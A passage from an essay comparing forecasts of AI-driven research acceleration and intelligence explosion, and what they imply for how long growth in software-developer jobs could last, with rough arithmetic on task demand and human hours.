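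The strongest evidence for this comes from inside Anthropic, where METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The useless tests that models designed for METR also count against Patel, because designing good tests is part of AI research.

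Two other researchers gave forecasts on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. He doubts that AI can improve itself many times over with a fixed supply of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave the same outcome a chance of over 50%.

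In October, Lambert (2026) took a middle position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, but not dramatically different in kind. Good ideas would then be worth more than good execution, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

If Patel is right, any expansion of jobs can last only three or four more years, about as long as a university degree. By Erdil's median estimate, it could last 13 or 14 years, long enough for someone in their fifties to reach retirement but not for a new graduate. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, better models would never end it.

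An expansion could also end well before full automation if human time per task falls faster than demand grows. If the fall from eight hours to half an hour takes until the end of 2030, the number of tasks must double every year to keep human hours constant. If it takes until the end of 2040, the number must grow by about 22% a year. Bessen estimates that American software output has been growing by about 9.3% a year, and at that rate the required 16-fold increase would take 31 years. Demand could grow faster as prices fall, but its growth rate would have to more than double even on the slower schedule.

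Employment figures for the next year or two won't reveal which forecast is right. Patel also believes that current models can't automate all white-collar work, which he attributes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) to their lack of basic learning abilities. If AI gains those abilities only after automating AI research, developer jobs could keep growing almost until then. Employers' expectations matter sooner, because a company that takes three years to train a graduate has little reason to start if it believes Patel's forecast, but good reason if it believes Erdil's.
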